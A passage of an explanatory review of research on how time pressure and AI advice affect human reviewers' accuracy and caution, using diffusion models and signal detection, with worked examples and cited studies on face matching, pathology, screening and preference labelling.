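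The comparison must include something the fit didn't use, because three formulas with three unknowns will reproduce Farid's accuracy, mean and variance exactly, however badly the model describes him. The table shows the times by which the model predicts various shares of his answers will have arrived, next to the times for an imaginary reviewer with the same accuracy, mean and variance whose times follow a bell curve.

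| Share of answers given | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from Farid's estimates | 3.6 s | 4.0 s | 4.5 s | 5.4 s | 7.1 s |
| Bell-curve times | 3.0 s | 4.2 s | 5.0 s | 5.9 s | 7.1 s |

Both reviewers would get the same EZ estimates, but the second reviewer's would be meaningless. About one in ten of her answers takes less time than her estimated non-decision time. The standard model can produce only response times that bunch at the fast end and trail off slowly. Boag and colleagues point out that short deadlines tend to make the times more symmetrical, because people accept less evidence as the deadline approaches. Checking the shape of the distribution is therefore especially important in a study of time pressure.

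The same comparison should cover hits, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances separately in each condition. A model can match the overall distribution of response times and still predict that misses are slow when they are the fastest answers.

A second kind of simulation belongs at the planning stage. The analyst simulates reviewers with known drift rates and boundaries, gives them as many items as the real study will have, fits the model to their answers and checks whether the fit recovers those values. If halving the reviewers' caution often appears in the fit as a small change in drift, the study needs more items or a simpler model.

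### Does hurrying change only caution?

Many analyses assume that time pressure leaves the drift rate unchanged. If that assumption is wrong, the model can still appear to fit well. Suppose time pressure lowers Elena's boundary from 6 to 3.75 and her drift rate from 0.4 to 0.32, which reduces her accuracy to 76.9%. An analyst who holds her drift rate at 0.4 would match that accuracy with a boundary of 3, overstating her loss of caution, and would have to add 1.1 seconds to her non-decision time to match her average response time. The mistake would show in the spread of her response times, which would have a variance of 6.3 where the fitted model predicts 2.6.

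The experiments by Ratcliff and his colleagues described earlier support the assumption, and so does *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia* (Herz, Bange and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 13 people with Parkinson's disease and 15 healthy people of similar age judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On each trial, they were told to be either fast, with a two-second limit, or accurate, with a three-second limit. The researchers let caution, drift rate and non-decision time change between instructions. Caution fell by between 0.12 and 0.40 (a 95% interval), and neither of the others changed reliably. However, the interval for drift rate, −0.25 to +0.24, leaves room for a modest change in either direction.

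*The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that comes closer to oversight. In it, 37 students and 19 pathologists looked at images of single white blood cells and judged whether each was a "blast" cell, a sign of acute leukaemia. Three specialists had already agreed on the right answers. In accuracy blocks, participants had five seconds per image. In speed blocks, they had one second, roughly the specialists' median time, and saw a "Too Slow!" message if they exceeded it.

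| | d′, five seconds | d′, one second |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Less experienced pathologists | 2.22 | 1.86 |
| More experienced pathologists | 2.73 | 2.50 |

The pathologists' d′ fell by at least as much as the students', but only the students' loss was statistically significant. With nine or ten pathologists in each group, the experiment had little chance of detecting a drop of that size, so the result doesn't show that experience protected them.

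Trueblood and colleagues then fitted a diffusion model to each condition separately, so that any quantity could change. The main change was in caution, which fell for both students and pathologists. Neither group showed any sign of leaning towards one answer before seeing the image. This suggests that if a laboratory speeds up its reviewers, experts would lose accuracy because they stop sooner, not because they see less in each moment.

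The evidence is more limited for the pathologists than for the students. The pathologists made almost no mistakes on the easy images when they had five seconds, so the researchers had to leave those images out of that fit. They also pooled all the pathologists, because two groups of nine or ten were too small for hierarchical fitting. The model reproduced most choice rates and average times well but reproduced long response times less well.

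Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) tested the assumption directly in *The Hare and the Tortoise* and found evidence against it. In a new experiment on judging brightness, stressing speed lowered both people's caution and the quality of the evidence they gathered. The result held for two leading models and for a test that used no model. Both models also showed this pattern in existing data on telling words from non-words and in a new memory experiment. Boag and colleagues list several later replications.

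Lerche and Voss (2018), in *Speed–accuracy manipulations and diffusion modeling*, examined a different side effect. Estimated non-decision time tends to be shorter when people hurry, which could have been a fitting error that attributed some of the change in caution to non-decision time. They simulated data with typical values and found no such error, so people probably do speed up the parts of the task outside the decision itself. An overseer under pressure may well scroll and click faster, which would save time without reducing accuracy.

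Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, found that evidence appeared to build up faster under pressure, the opposite of what Rae and colleagues found. Ninety-nine people repeatedly chose among four options that paid different amounts, with either 400 milliseconds or unlimited time for each choice. Under the time limit, their caution and non-decision time each fell by about half a standard deviation, while their drift rates rose by 0.7 standard deviations. But they earned less and repeated their previous choice more often, so the faster build-up may reflect habit more than better use of information. Wu and colleagues also used a different model with four answers, in which a higher drift rate can mean a faster build-up towards every option, good or bad.

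Hurrying lowers caution in all of these studies, but its effect on drift rate depends on the task. The studies in which drift rate stayed the same all used simple displays, so they provide little evidence that it would stay the same for reviewers who have to skip pages.

### Judgments that last minutes

The model can be used for decisions that take several seconds, so the usual advice to keep it to decisions of about a second is more cautious than necessary. In *Experimental validation of the diffusion model based on a slow response time paradigm*, Lerche and Voss (2017) ran three experiments with a task that took people several seconds per judgment. They changed its difficulty, stressed speed or accuracy, complicated the physical response, and paid more for one answer than for the other. Each change was meant to move one quantity in the model, and the results resembled those from fast tasks.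 In *Diffusion Modeling and Intelligence*, Lerche, von Krause and colleagues (2020) gave 125 people 18 tasks, some averaging about 0.6 seconds and others about 3, and found that drift rates were related to intelligence.

This is encouraging for caption checking and passport control. It is weak evidence about a ten-minute code review, which differs more in length from a three-second task than that task does from a glance. Time pressure also affects accuracy in longer tasks. Trueblood and colleagues cite a study of laboratory staff who screened slides for abnormal cells with an automated system's help. When their time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, the share of slides they flagged as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. But this loss of accuracy doesn't show that the diffusion model describes how the staff worked.

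Long judgments often vary too little in duration for the diffusion model. For someone who is right 76.9% of the time, the model predicts that the standard deviation of decision times is about 80% of their average. Suppose an attorney with that accuracy takes four minutes per file on average, with a standard deviation of one minute. The EZ method would attribute 165 of her 240 seconds to non-decision time, because a standard deviation of 60 seconds implies an average decision time of only 75 seconds. She probably spends those 165 seconds reading pages she always reads, which is part of judging the file in a way that waiting for a page to load is not. If a tighter time limit then shortened her estimated non-decision time, she might be skipping a page that mattered.

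Long judgments also tend to have several stages. Ana, the software engineer, reads the change, runs the tests, rereads a suspicious function and perhaps asks a colleague. She chooses which stage to do next, and each provides evidence of a different quality, which violates the standard model's assumption of a constant drift rate. While Ana waits three minutes for test results, she accumulates no evidence, and then a great deal arrives at once.

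Reviewers sometimes answer without reading. Suppose Elena, working without a time limit, starts accepting every fifth caption after two seconds without looking at it, and judges the rest as before. In a test with half the captions flawed, the EZ estimate of her drift rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.30, and the estimate of her boundary only from 6 to 5.4. The newspaper might conclude that she needs better pictures or more training, even though she judges the captions she reads as well as before. A fit that estimates the share of guesses separately can avoid this mistake if the guesses are clearly faster than the other answers.

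Reviewers may also change over a shift. Boag and colleagues note that drift rates rise as people learn a task and fall as they tire, and that people sometimes become less cautious towards the end because they want to finish. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (Schumacher, Schnuerch and colleagues, 2024) tested a diffusion model that can follow such changes. Fourteen people judged whether patches contained more blue or orange pixels. The difficulty changed every 8 or 16 trials, and the instruction to be fast or accurate changed every 48. Although the model received only the answers and response times, its estimates closely followed both schedules. The versions that fitted best allowed gradual changes as well as sudden jumps.

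Each of those people completed 800 trials. A reviewer who needs four minutes per file would take more than 53 hours to do the same. A quicker check is to fit the first and second halves of each session separately. If the estimates differ much, a single value for the whole session doesn't describe either half.

### Rival models

In the diffusion model, anything that counts for accepting counts equally against rejecting. The *linear ballistic accumulator*, which Wu and colleagues used, drops that assumption. Each answer has its own total, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. Within one judgment, each total rises in a straight line, without noise, but the starting points and speeds vary from one judgment to the next. Suppose the threshold is 5, "accept" starts at 1 and rises by 0.8 per second, and "reject" starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 per second. "Accept" is chosen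 after 5 seconds, because "reject" would take 6 seconds to reach the threshold.

The racing model is attractive for oversight because a third total can stand for "send to a colleague". In this model, a caption that gives strong reasons both to accept and to reject would produce a quick answer, whereas in the diffusion model those reasons would cancel out and the answer would be slow. According to Boag and colleagues, the models often lead to the same conclusions about caution and evidence when there are two possible answers. If they disagree about a particular study, readers should know, because the conclusion then depends on the choice of model, which the data may not settle.

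*Urgency models* add a pressure to answer that grows with time, and are mathematically equivalent to models with shrinking boundaries. They are hard to fit from answers and judgment times alone. How far the boundary has shrunk depends on how long the reviewer has been deciding, which is the judgment time minus the non-decision time. Errors in the estimates of shrinkage and non-decision time can therefore offset each other. An oversight platform can measure part of the non-decision time directly by recording when each page finished loading and when the reviewer moved to the button.

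A more flexible model always matches the data it was fitted to at least as well as any simpler model that is a special case of it. It is fairer to compare models by fitting each one to part of every reviewer's answers and seeing which best predicts the rest.

### When the model doesn't fit

If the simulated times look nothing like the real ones, the estimates of caution and drift rate shouldn't be reported. An organisation can still use a speed-accuracy curve, which needs only hit and false alarm rates at several randomly assigned time limits and requires no assumption about how evidence builds up. Although the curve doesn't explain why reviewers miss more flaws in two minutes than in five, it shows how many more they miss, which may be enough for a decision about workload.

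The other option is to model the stages separately, if the platform records them. Suppose Ana first skims each change and decides whether to run the tests. She approves whatever she doesn't test. When she runs the tests, she rejects 90% of flawed changes and 5% of sound ones.

| | Flawed changes tested | Sound changes tested | Flawed changes rejected | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
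| No time pressure | 70% | 40% | 63% | 2% |
| Time pressure | 40% | 15% | 36% | 0.75% |

Time pressure seems to make Ana more reluctant to run tests, not less sensitive to flaws. When she chooses which changes to test, her d′ is 0.78 with or without time pressure, but her criterion rises from −0.14 to +0.64, so she needs to be more suspicious before she spends time on a test. She reads test results as well as before. The drop in her d′ from 2.4 to 2.1 appears when it is calculated from her final answers, without separating the stages. Her company could recover most of the missed flaws by running the tests automatically on every change.

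## What an AI recommendation does to judgment when time is short

Suppose Elena's newspaper adds a second AI system that compares each caption with its photograph and recommends "accept" or "reject" just before she sees them. Most of its recommendations are right, so it could make her more accurate. But her job includes catching the wrong ones, and she may do that less well when she has to hurry. How much worse she does depends on how the recommendation influences her judgment.

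### Four ways advice could work

The recommendation could move Elena's starting point towards the advised answer. It could bias her drift towards that answer, so that an ambiguous badge counts a little more in its favour. It could lower her caution, because another system has already checked the caption. Or she could copy the recommendation on some captions without looking at the picture, and judge the rest as before.

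Without advice, Elena has a drift rate of 0.4 and a boundary of 6, so she is right 92% of the time, and her right and wrong answers both take 6.3 seconds on average. The table compares the mechanisms when each is just strong enough that she overrules only 80% of wrong recommendations. She falls to 80% if her starting point moves 1 unit closer to the advised answer, if she gains an extra drift of 0.164 towards it, if her boundary drops to 3.5, or if she copies one recommendation in eight after a one-second glance. The times exclude non-decision time.

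| What the advice changes | Correct when advice is right | Correct when advice is wrong | Time to overrule wrong advice | Time to follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 97% | 80% | 7.7 s | 4.4 s |
| Drift | 97% | 80% | 7.7 s | 7.7 s |
| Caution | 80% | 80% | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |
| Copying some answers | 93% | 80% | 6.3 s | 3.0 s |

Lower caution is the only mechanism that makes Elena worse even when the advice is right. As before, an analyst can't distinguish a shifted starting point from a shifted drift by accuracy, but can by the speed of her mistakes. They are quick if the starting point shifted, because she began close to the wrong answer, and slow if the drift shifted, because the picture and the recommendation favor different answers. The analyst needs response times for mistakes made after wrong advice, and a study with an accurate AI system has few of those.

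The mechanisms also have different effects when Elena hurries. Suppose she halves her boundary to 3, so that she is right 77% of the time without advice. If the recommendation still moves her starting point by 1, she now overrules only 36% of wrong recommendations. If it adds the same 0.164 to her drift as before, she overrules 67%. A shift of 1 covers a third of the distance from the midpoint to the boundary when she is unhurried, and two thirds when she hurries. Hurrying can therefore make her depend much more on the advice even if she trusts it no more than before.

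### Faces seen for two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues tested time pressure and AI advice together by asking 129 people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw 26 pairs for two seconds each, 26 for five and 26 for ten. After the photographs disappeared, the participant gave a first answer, with no limit on response time. The participant then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final one. Participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

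The researchers report accuracy after advice and the average of accuracy before and after it. We can work out accuracy before advice from those two figures. At two seconds, for example, the average was 70.2% and accuracy after advice was 77.6%, so accuracy before advice must have been 62.8%.

| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 92.3% |
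| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 92.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 92.3% |

If people favoured neither answer, their d′ before advice was about 0.65 after two seconds of viewing, 0.80 after five and 0.91 after ten. If d′ grew with the square root of viewing time, it would have reached 1.46 at ten seconds. The levelling-off formula for items that differ in how much evidence they offer fits much better. A curve through the two-second and ten-second values predicts 0.82 at five seconds, close to the actual 0.80, and has a ceiling of about 1.05, or 70% correct. This is only a rough check, because the curve has two unknowns and there are three points. People may also have stopped looking before ten seconds, since they usually decide about a face within five or six.

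The system helped most at two seconds, where it raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with 12 at ten seconds. People also changed their answers more often, on 17.7% of pairs at two seconds and 14.8% at ten. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance under time pressure, but they also note that people's first answers were less accurate with less time, so people disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch.

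That may explain nearly the whole effect. Someone who settled every disagreement with the system by tossing a coin would have a final accuracy halfway between their own and the system's, which gives 77.6%, 78.9% and 80.0% for the three viewing times. The real figures were 77.6%, 79.3% and 79.8%, so people may have given the system about the same weight at every viewing time.

### Errors that people accepted

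The system made two errors at each viewing time, one on a matching pair and one on a pair of different people. After seeing its wrong answers, people's accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% of its original level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. These falls did not differ significantly (p = .29). Each viewing time had only 258 judgments of wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

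Accuracy on those pairs, averaged over first and final answers, fell significantly as viewing time shrank. Together with the percentage falls, this implies that people's final answers caught at least an eighth fewer of the system's errors at two seconds than at ten. The test result does not contradict this, because it concerns only whether the advice did more damage under pressure.

Judging by how often people switched, their first answers were right on roughly 45% of the pairs that the system got wrong, and their final answers on roughly 27%. They overruled about 17% of its correct answers. If the system's errors are the signal people had to detect, H is 0.27 and F is 0.17, so d′ is about 0.3 and c is about +0.8. Measured against the true identity of the faces, the same final answers have a d′ of about 1.6, so people made fairly accurate decisions with the system's help but could barely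 tell when it was wrong.

Part of the reason is that the system's errors fell on hard pairs. Hua and colleagues took a real recognition system that got every pair right and reversed its answer on pairs where it had been least certain. People also found those pairs hard. An overseer who struggles with the same cases as the AI will catch few of its errors, however long they look.

The experiment has two limitations. An earlier version with easier faces had a similar pattern of results, but the effects were not significant, perhaps because people were already too accurate without help. Also, the advice came after the photographs had disappeared, so it couldn't change how people looked at them. A passport officer who sees the system's verdict first may examine the face differently.

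### How far people fall short of the statistical best

At ten seconds, people using the system reached a d′ of 1.7, while the system alone had 2.9. Combining their own evidence perfectly with the system's would have given them about 3.0. People also fall short of this ideal on tasks without faces or time pressure. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shortfall in three experiments with no time limit. People judged whether a random pattern contained more blue or more orange dots. An automated aid with a d′ of 3, right 93% of the time, gave its answer before each pattern appeared.

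On their own, people had a d′ of about 2, and combining their judgments with the aid's could have raised it to about 3.6 at best. With the aid they reached only about 2.5, less than they would have scored by copying it. Bartlett and McCarley compared this result with the d′ that several strategies would have achieved. The table shows each strategy's d′ minus people's actual d′.

| Strategy | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
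|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh both sources perfectly | +1.06 | +0.98 | +0.97 |
| Move the cut-off by the ideal amount after each recommendation | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.66 |
| Answer "orange" if either the person or the aid does | +0.52 | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| Rely only on whichever is better, the person or the aid | +0.37 | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| Side with the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
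| Toss a coin in each disagreement | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 |

People's sensitivity was closest to that of someone who sides with the aid as often as it is right. But they probably weren't using that strategy, because it would have moved their answers much further towards the aid's recommendations. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test a common explanation, that people move their cut-off in the advised direction but not far enough.

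People didn't benefit more from the aid when it also gave a number for how strong its evidence was, though a perfect user could have used that number to do better. Their d′ rose by 0.48 and 0.58 in the first and third experiments, where the aid gave the number, and by 0.55 in the second, where it gave only its answer. In the third experiment, people also earned points for correct answers and lost them for mistakes, but their d′ was still almost a full unit below the best possible.

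### Where the advice enters the decision

Neither Hua and colleagues nor Bartlett and McCarley modelled response times, so their results don't show which mechanism produced them. Strickland and colleagues (2021) modelled them in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. In their study, 24 people each decided 2,400 times whether two aircraft would come too close to each other, sometimes alone and sometimes with an aid that was right 90% of the time. People were more accurate when the aid was right, and less accurate and slower when it was wrong.

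Strickland and colleagues explained both effects with a racing model, which keeps a separate total of the evidence for each answer. In their account, advice slows the build-up for the answer it contradicts but doesn't give the recommended answer a head start, so people still have to look at the aircraft before they can respond.

Suppose Elena sees a flawed caption and both thresholds are at 4. Without advice, her total for "reject" rises by 0.8 per second and reaches the threshold in 5 seconds. Her total for "accept" rises by 0.5 per second and would take 8. If the system wrongly recommends accepting and this slows "reject" to 0.6 per second, she still rejects the caption, but after 6.7 seconds. If the advice slowed "reject" to 0.4, it would take 10 seconds, and she would wrongly accept the caption after 8.

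This mechanism works well when Elena has plenty of time, because wrong advice mostly delays her. But with a six-second deadline, time runs out before she can reject the caption. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) raise this concern in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, a review of such models in aviation, driving, medicine and ship surveillance. In every study they reviewed that increased time pressure, people lowered their thresholds, which would make Elena answer sooner. But the advice would still slow the answer that contradicts it.

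Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, then asked whether people treat an aid as an adviser or let it trigger their answer directly, which resembles Elena's copying. They compared an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. The more reliable aid had larger effects on people's choices and response times, and people trusted it more. When people gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they again took longer than they did without an aid. That delay alone doesn't identify the mechanism, since a shifted starting point would also slow them down. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (2026) provides code for researchers who want to fit the model to their own data.

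Other work suggests that a recommendation affects the starting point. Boag and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a cue before judging medical images. The cue named the correct diagnosis 65% of the time, and it biased people towards the diagnosis it named. *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (van Rossum, 2025), comes closest to addressing hurried oversight. Its 74 participants judged patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The advice was right 60% or 80% of the time, and participants had either enough time or too little.

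In van Rossum's diffusion model, advice mainly affected the starting point. People started closer to agreeing when the advice was better and when they were hurried. But when they had enough time, they started out leaning against the poorer AI advice, even though it was right more often than not. Time pressure weakened that bias, but it didn't make people rely more on the better AI advice. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was good.

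The formula for the best starting point helps to interpret these results, if p now stands for the chance that the advice is right. The best shift towards the advised answer doesn't depend on the boundary. With Elena's drift rate of 0.4, it is 0.5 for advice that is right 60% of the time and 1.7 for advice that is right 80% of the time. When she is unhurried, a shift of 1.7 moves her starting point from 3 to 4.7, which is still below the boundary of 6, so she can still change her mind after looking at the picture. When she hurries, her midpoint is 1.5 and her boundary is 3, so the same shift takes her past the boundary before she looks. She should then copy the advice, because it is right 80% of the time and she is right only 77% of the time on her own.

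It can therefore be sensible to lean more towards good advice under time pressure. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it is never sensible to lean against advice that is right 60% of the time, so time pressure may have helped van Rossum's participants with the poorer AI advice by weakening their lean against it. An overseer whose lean against the AI weakened in the same way would still let more of its errors through.

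It's not yet clear whether advice acts mainly on the build-up of evidence or on the starting point. Strickland and van Rossum used different tasks, and a task that takes several seconds gives people more of a chance to weigh advice against what they see. A study could test the two accounts on the same data by checking how fast people make mistakes after wrong advice.

### Is it the advice or the label "AI"?

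People may also respond to the fact that advice comes from an AI. van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, showed people X-rays with a verdict of "fractured" or "not fractured" and asked whether they agreed. The verdict supposedly came from an AI in some blocks. In others it came from people, who were fellow participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The analysis of each experiment included 46 people.

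People took longer over AI advice than over human advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. Van Maanen and colleagues attribute this to greater caution with AI advice, and found no sign that evidence built up at a different speed. People also began with a preference for agreeing with the advice, whatever its source, and this preference was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between AI and human advice.

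Some of the apparent difference in caution may come from the evidence itself. In both experiments, the best-fitting version of the model let the distance to the threshold depend on whether the advice was right. People can't know that before they look at the X-ray, and Boag and colleagues point out that it would be circular for the amount of evidence someone requires to depend on the answer they are trying to find. The experiments also didn't vary time pressure, so they don't show whether people keep this extra caution when they have to hurry.

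Just believing that an AI is helping can change performance. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, told 64 people that an AI was adapting a letter-recognition task to them in some blocks but not in others. No block actually used an AI. In a diffusion model analysis, people gathered evidence faster and had shorter non-decision times when they thought the AI was active.

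In a study that only compares trials with and without advice, this placebo effect could look like an effect of the advice on drift. Comparing right advice with wrong advice helps to separate the two effects. If Elena merely concentrates harder because an AI is involved, she should be more accurate with either kind of advice. If the advice itself contributes to her drift, wrong advice should make her less accurate.

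### Looking less when an AI has already looked

Advice may also change how much evidence people gather. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search an image for target letters in a simulated medical task. According to Hua and colleagues, time pressure harmed performance, but a highly reliable aid reduced the harm. People with both the aid and a tight time limit also searched less of the image.

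In Rieger and Manzey (2020), people viewed luggage X-rays for 4.5 or 9 seconds with a reliable aid, an unreliable aid or no aid. Hua and colleagues cite a luggage-screening study in which time pressure hurt only the people who worked without an aid. Such a result doesn't show that an organisation's aided screeners have enough time. Their accuracy could hold up because they look less and follow the aid more, which would fail on the bags the aid gets wrong.

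A record of what people looked at would help settle the question. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), people uncovered each X-ray with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they had seen before deciding. An oversight platform could similarly log which pages or files a reviewer opens.

In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), participants steered a ship among six others and tried to identify the one that was hunting or shadowing them. Each move gave them more evidence, and they could stop whenever they felt sure, so the experiment showed how much evidence they chose to gather. An aid that highlighted the most likely suspect made people faster and more accurate, but they still identified fewer hostile ships than they could have. Explaining the highlight made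 little difference. The shorter times are consistent with lower caution, although following good advice would also save time.

### Hurried experts

Most of the people in these experiments were not professionals, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round.

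Without the AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points with no countdown and 15.3 with one. With the AI, it was 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown seemed to increase error less when experts had the AI's help, but this difference was not significant.

Rosbach and colleagues looked for cases in which the AI misled someone by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a cut-off that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, people who had first been correct gave a wrong estimate that agreed with the AI's. In 29 others, people corrected a wrong first estimate after receiving correct AI advice. The 38 harmful cases were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition.

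Those errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the AI's influence more severe, though not more frequent. But each group had 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference has a standard error of about 6 points and could be due to chance.

The experts also appeared to give the AI more weight when they hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a significant difference. However, the scale only compares how far the second estimate is from the first with how far it is from the AI's, so it counts even a move away from the AI as reliance. If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert then says 30%, reliance is 0.5. If the expert instead moves to 10%, reliance is still 0.25.

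An expert whose estimates vary more when hurried could therefore seem to rely more on the AI. Random variation could also account for some of the 38 harmful cases, since an expert who says 24% might say 27% two weeks later without any advice. A third round, in which the experts repeated the task without the AI, would have shown how often that happens.

### Seeing the advice before or after answering

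*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier experiments on whether it matters when advice appears. Participants played doctors who used symptoms and a set of rules to work out which medicine to give a sick alien. One group saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before answering, a second saw them after giving an initial answer, and a third had no AI. A fourth group saw a random mix of these three arrangements.

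In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without a timer every five minutes. People who had worked under the timer kept behaving much the same way after it was gone. This carryover makes it risky to test the same reviewers with and without time pressure in quick succession. In the second experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with time pressure or without it.

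In that experiment, hurried people who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster than those in the other arrangements, but they also followed more of its wrong recommendations. Swaroop and colleagues didn't see this pattern among people without time pressure. Showing the recommendation first makes sense if speed matters most and the AI is nearly always right. If the reviewer is there to catch the AI's errors, asking for their own answer first looks safer, though it takes longer.

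People also differed a good deal in how often they followed wrong recommendations, and those who did so often in the first half of the session tended to do the same in the second. Among people who saw a mix of arrangements, only those who followed few wrong recommendations were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without it. Averages like those of Hua and colleagues may therefore combine some reviewers who improve on the AI with others who add nothing.

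### When accuracy rises but oversight doesn't

Results from these experiments seem to conflict on whether time pressure makes AI advice more useful or more dangerous. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and matched or beat the aid. The paper itself is a follow-up to that experiment and, as its title indicates, found only limited benefits. Haduong (2024) varied pay and time limits in a task of spotting spam reviews, and found that pressure sometimes improved people's use of AI advice and sometimes made it worse.

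Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate overall accuracy from how often people catch the AI's errors. Suppose the newspaper's system is right 90% of the time, and its recommendations move Elena's starting point by 1.

| | Elena alone | Elena with advice | System alone | Wrong recommendations she overrules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (boundary of 6) | 92% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Hurried (boundary of 3) | 77% | 89% | 90% | 36% |

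The advice raises her accuracy by 3 percentage points when she is unhurried and by 12 when she hurries. With the advice, she is 5 points more accurate than the system alone when she is unhurried, but slightly less accurate than the system when she hurries. Hurrying also raises the share of the system's errors that she lets through from a fifth to nearly two thirds.

Maximizing overall accuracy can even mean accepting almost all of an AI system's errors. In the face-matching experiment, the system was right 12 times out of 13, while people were right about two times out of three. If the system's errors had been unrelated to the difficulty of the pairs, a person maximizing accuracy would have overruled only about 1% of those errors, even after looking for ten seconds. People overruled many more errors than that, but in doing so they also rejected 17% of the system's correct answers.

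There is moderately good evidence that hurrying makes people catch fewer AI errors. Swaroop and colleagues found that people followed more wrong recommendations when they saw the recommendations first, and the results of Hua and colleagues imply that people catch fewer errors in two seconds than in ten. Rosbach and colleagues found no change in how often the AI misled experts, but with only 19 cases in each condition, they could have missed a sizeable change.

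An organisation that already uses an AI system should therefore compare its hurried reviewers both with unaided people and with the system alone. In the face-matching experiment, advice improved people's accuracy by 12 to 15 points, but their final answers were still 12 to 15 points less accurate than the system's. Reviewers like these would be worth having only if the errors they correct would do much more harm than the errors they introduce by overturning correct answers.

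## Reading response times in preference labels and live approvals

Two kinds of everyday work with AI could supply response times. People who label data for AI companies repeatedly pick the better of two answers, and software developers approve or refuse the actions that a coding agent proposes. In both cases a computer already records the choice and could easily record how long it took.

Neither the preference log nor the approval log contains known correct answers. This matters more for approvals, where someone has to catch mistakes, than for preference labels, where the company wants to learn what people prefer.

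### What a choice leaves out

Hana labels data for a company that trains a chatbot. She sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company uses her choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which her choice depends on the difference between the two scores:

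P(first answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−difference))

This is the diffusion model's accuracy formula with the difference in place of va. The drift rate v now measures how strongly Hana prefers the first answer, and the boundary a still measures her caution. Her choice probabilities depend only on the product va. If her drift rate is 0.4 and her boundary is 6, she picks the first answer 91.7% of the time over many similar pairs. Her colleague Ivan has a drift rate of 0.8 and a boundary of 3, so he also picks it 91.7% of the time. The company can't tell from their choices that his preference is twice as strong.

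Decision times can help. Score each choice as +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second. The average score is then 2P − 1, which equals tanh(va/2). The average decision time is still (a/2v) × tanh(va/2), so dividing one by the other cancels the tanh terms:

average signed choice / average decision time = 2v / a

Hana's average score is 0.834 and her average decision time is 6.25 seconds, so her ratio of score to time is 0.133. Ivan takes 1.56 seconds, so his is 0.533. For one person whose caution stays the same, the ratio is proportional to the strength of preference. Between Hana and Ivan, the ratio exaggerates the difference in preference strength because Ivan is also half as cautious.

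Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, built a learning method on this ratio. They found that times add most when preferences are strong, and the diffusion model shows why. These are Hana's figures for pairs that differ in how strongly she prefers the first answer:

| Strength of preference (v) | Picks the first answer | Mean decision time | Standard deviation |
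|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 8.7 s | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 92% | 6.3 s | 4.7 s |
| 0.8 | 99.2% | 3.7 s | 2.3 s |
| 1.6 | 99.99% | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Choices separate the first two rows well but barely separate the last two, since even at 0.8 she would pick the second answer only about once in 120 labels. Her average time halves between those last two rows, and that difference would show up after a modest number of labels. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shopper who skips nearly every product. The skips all look alike, but quick ones probably indicate stronger dislike.

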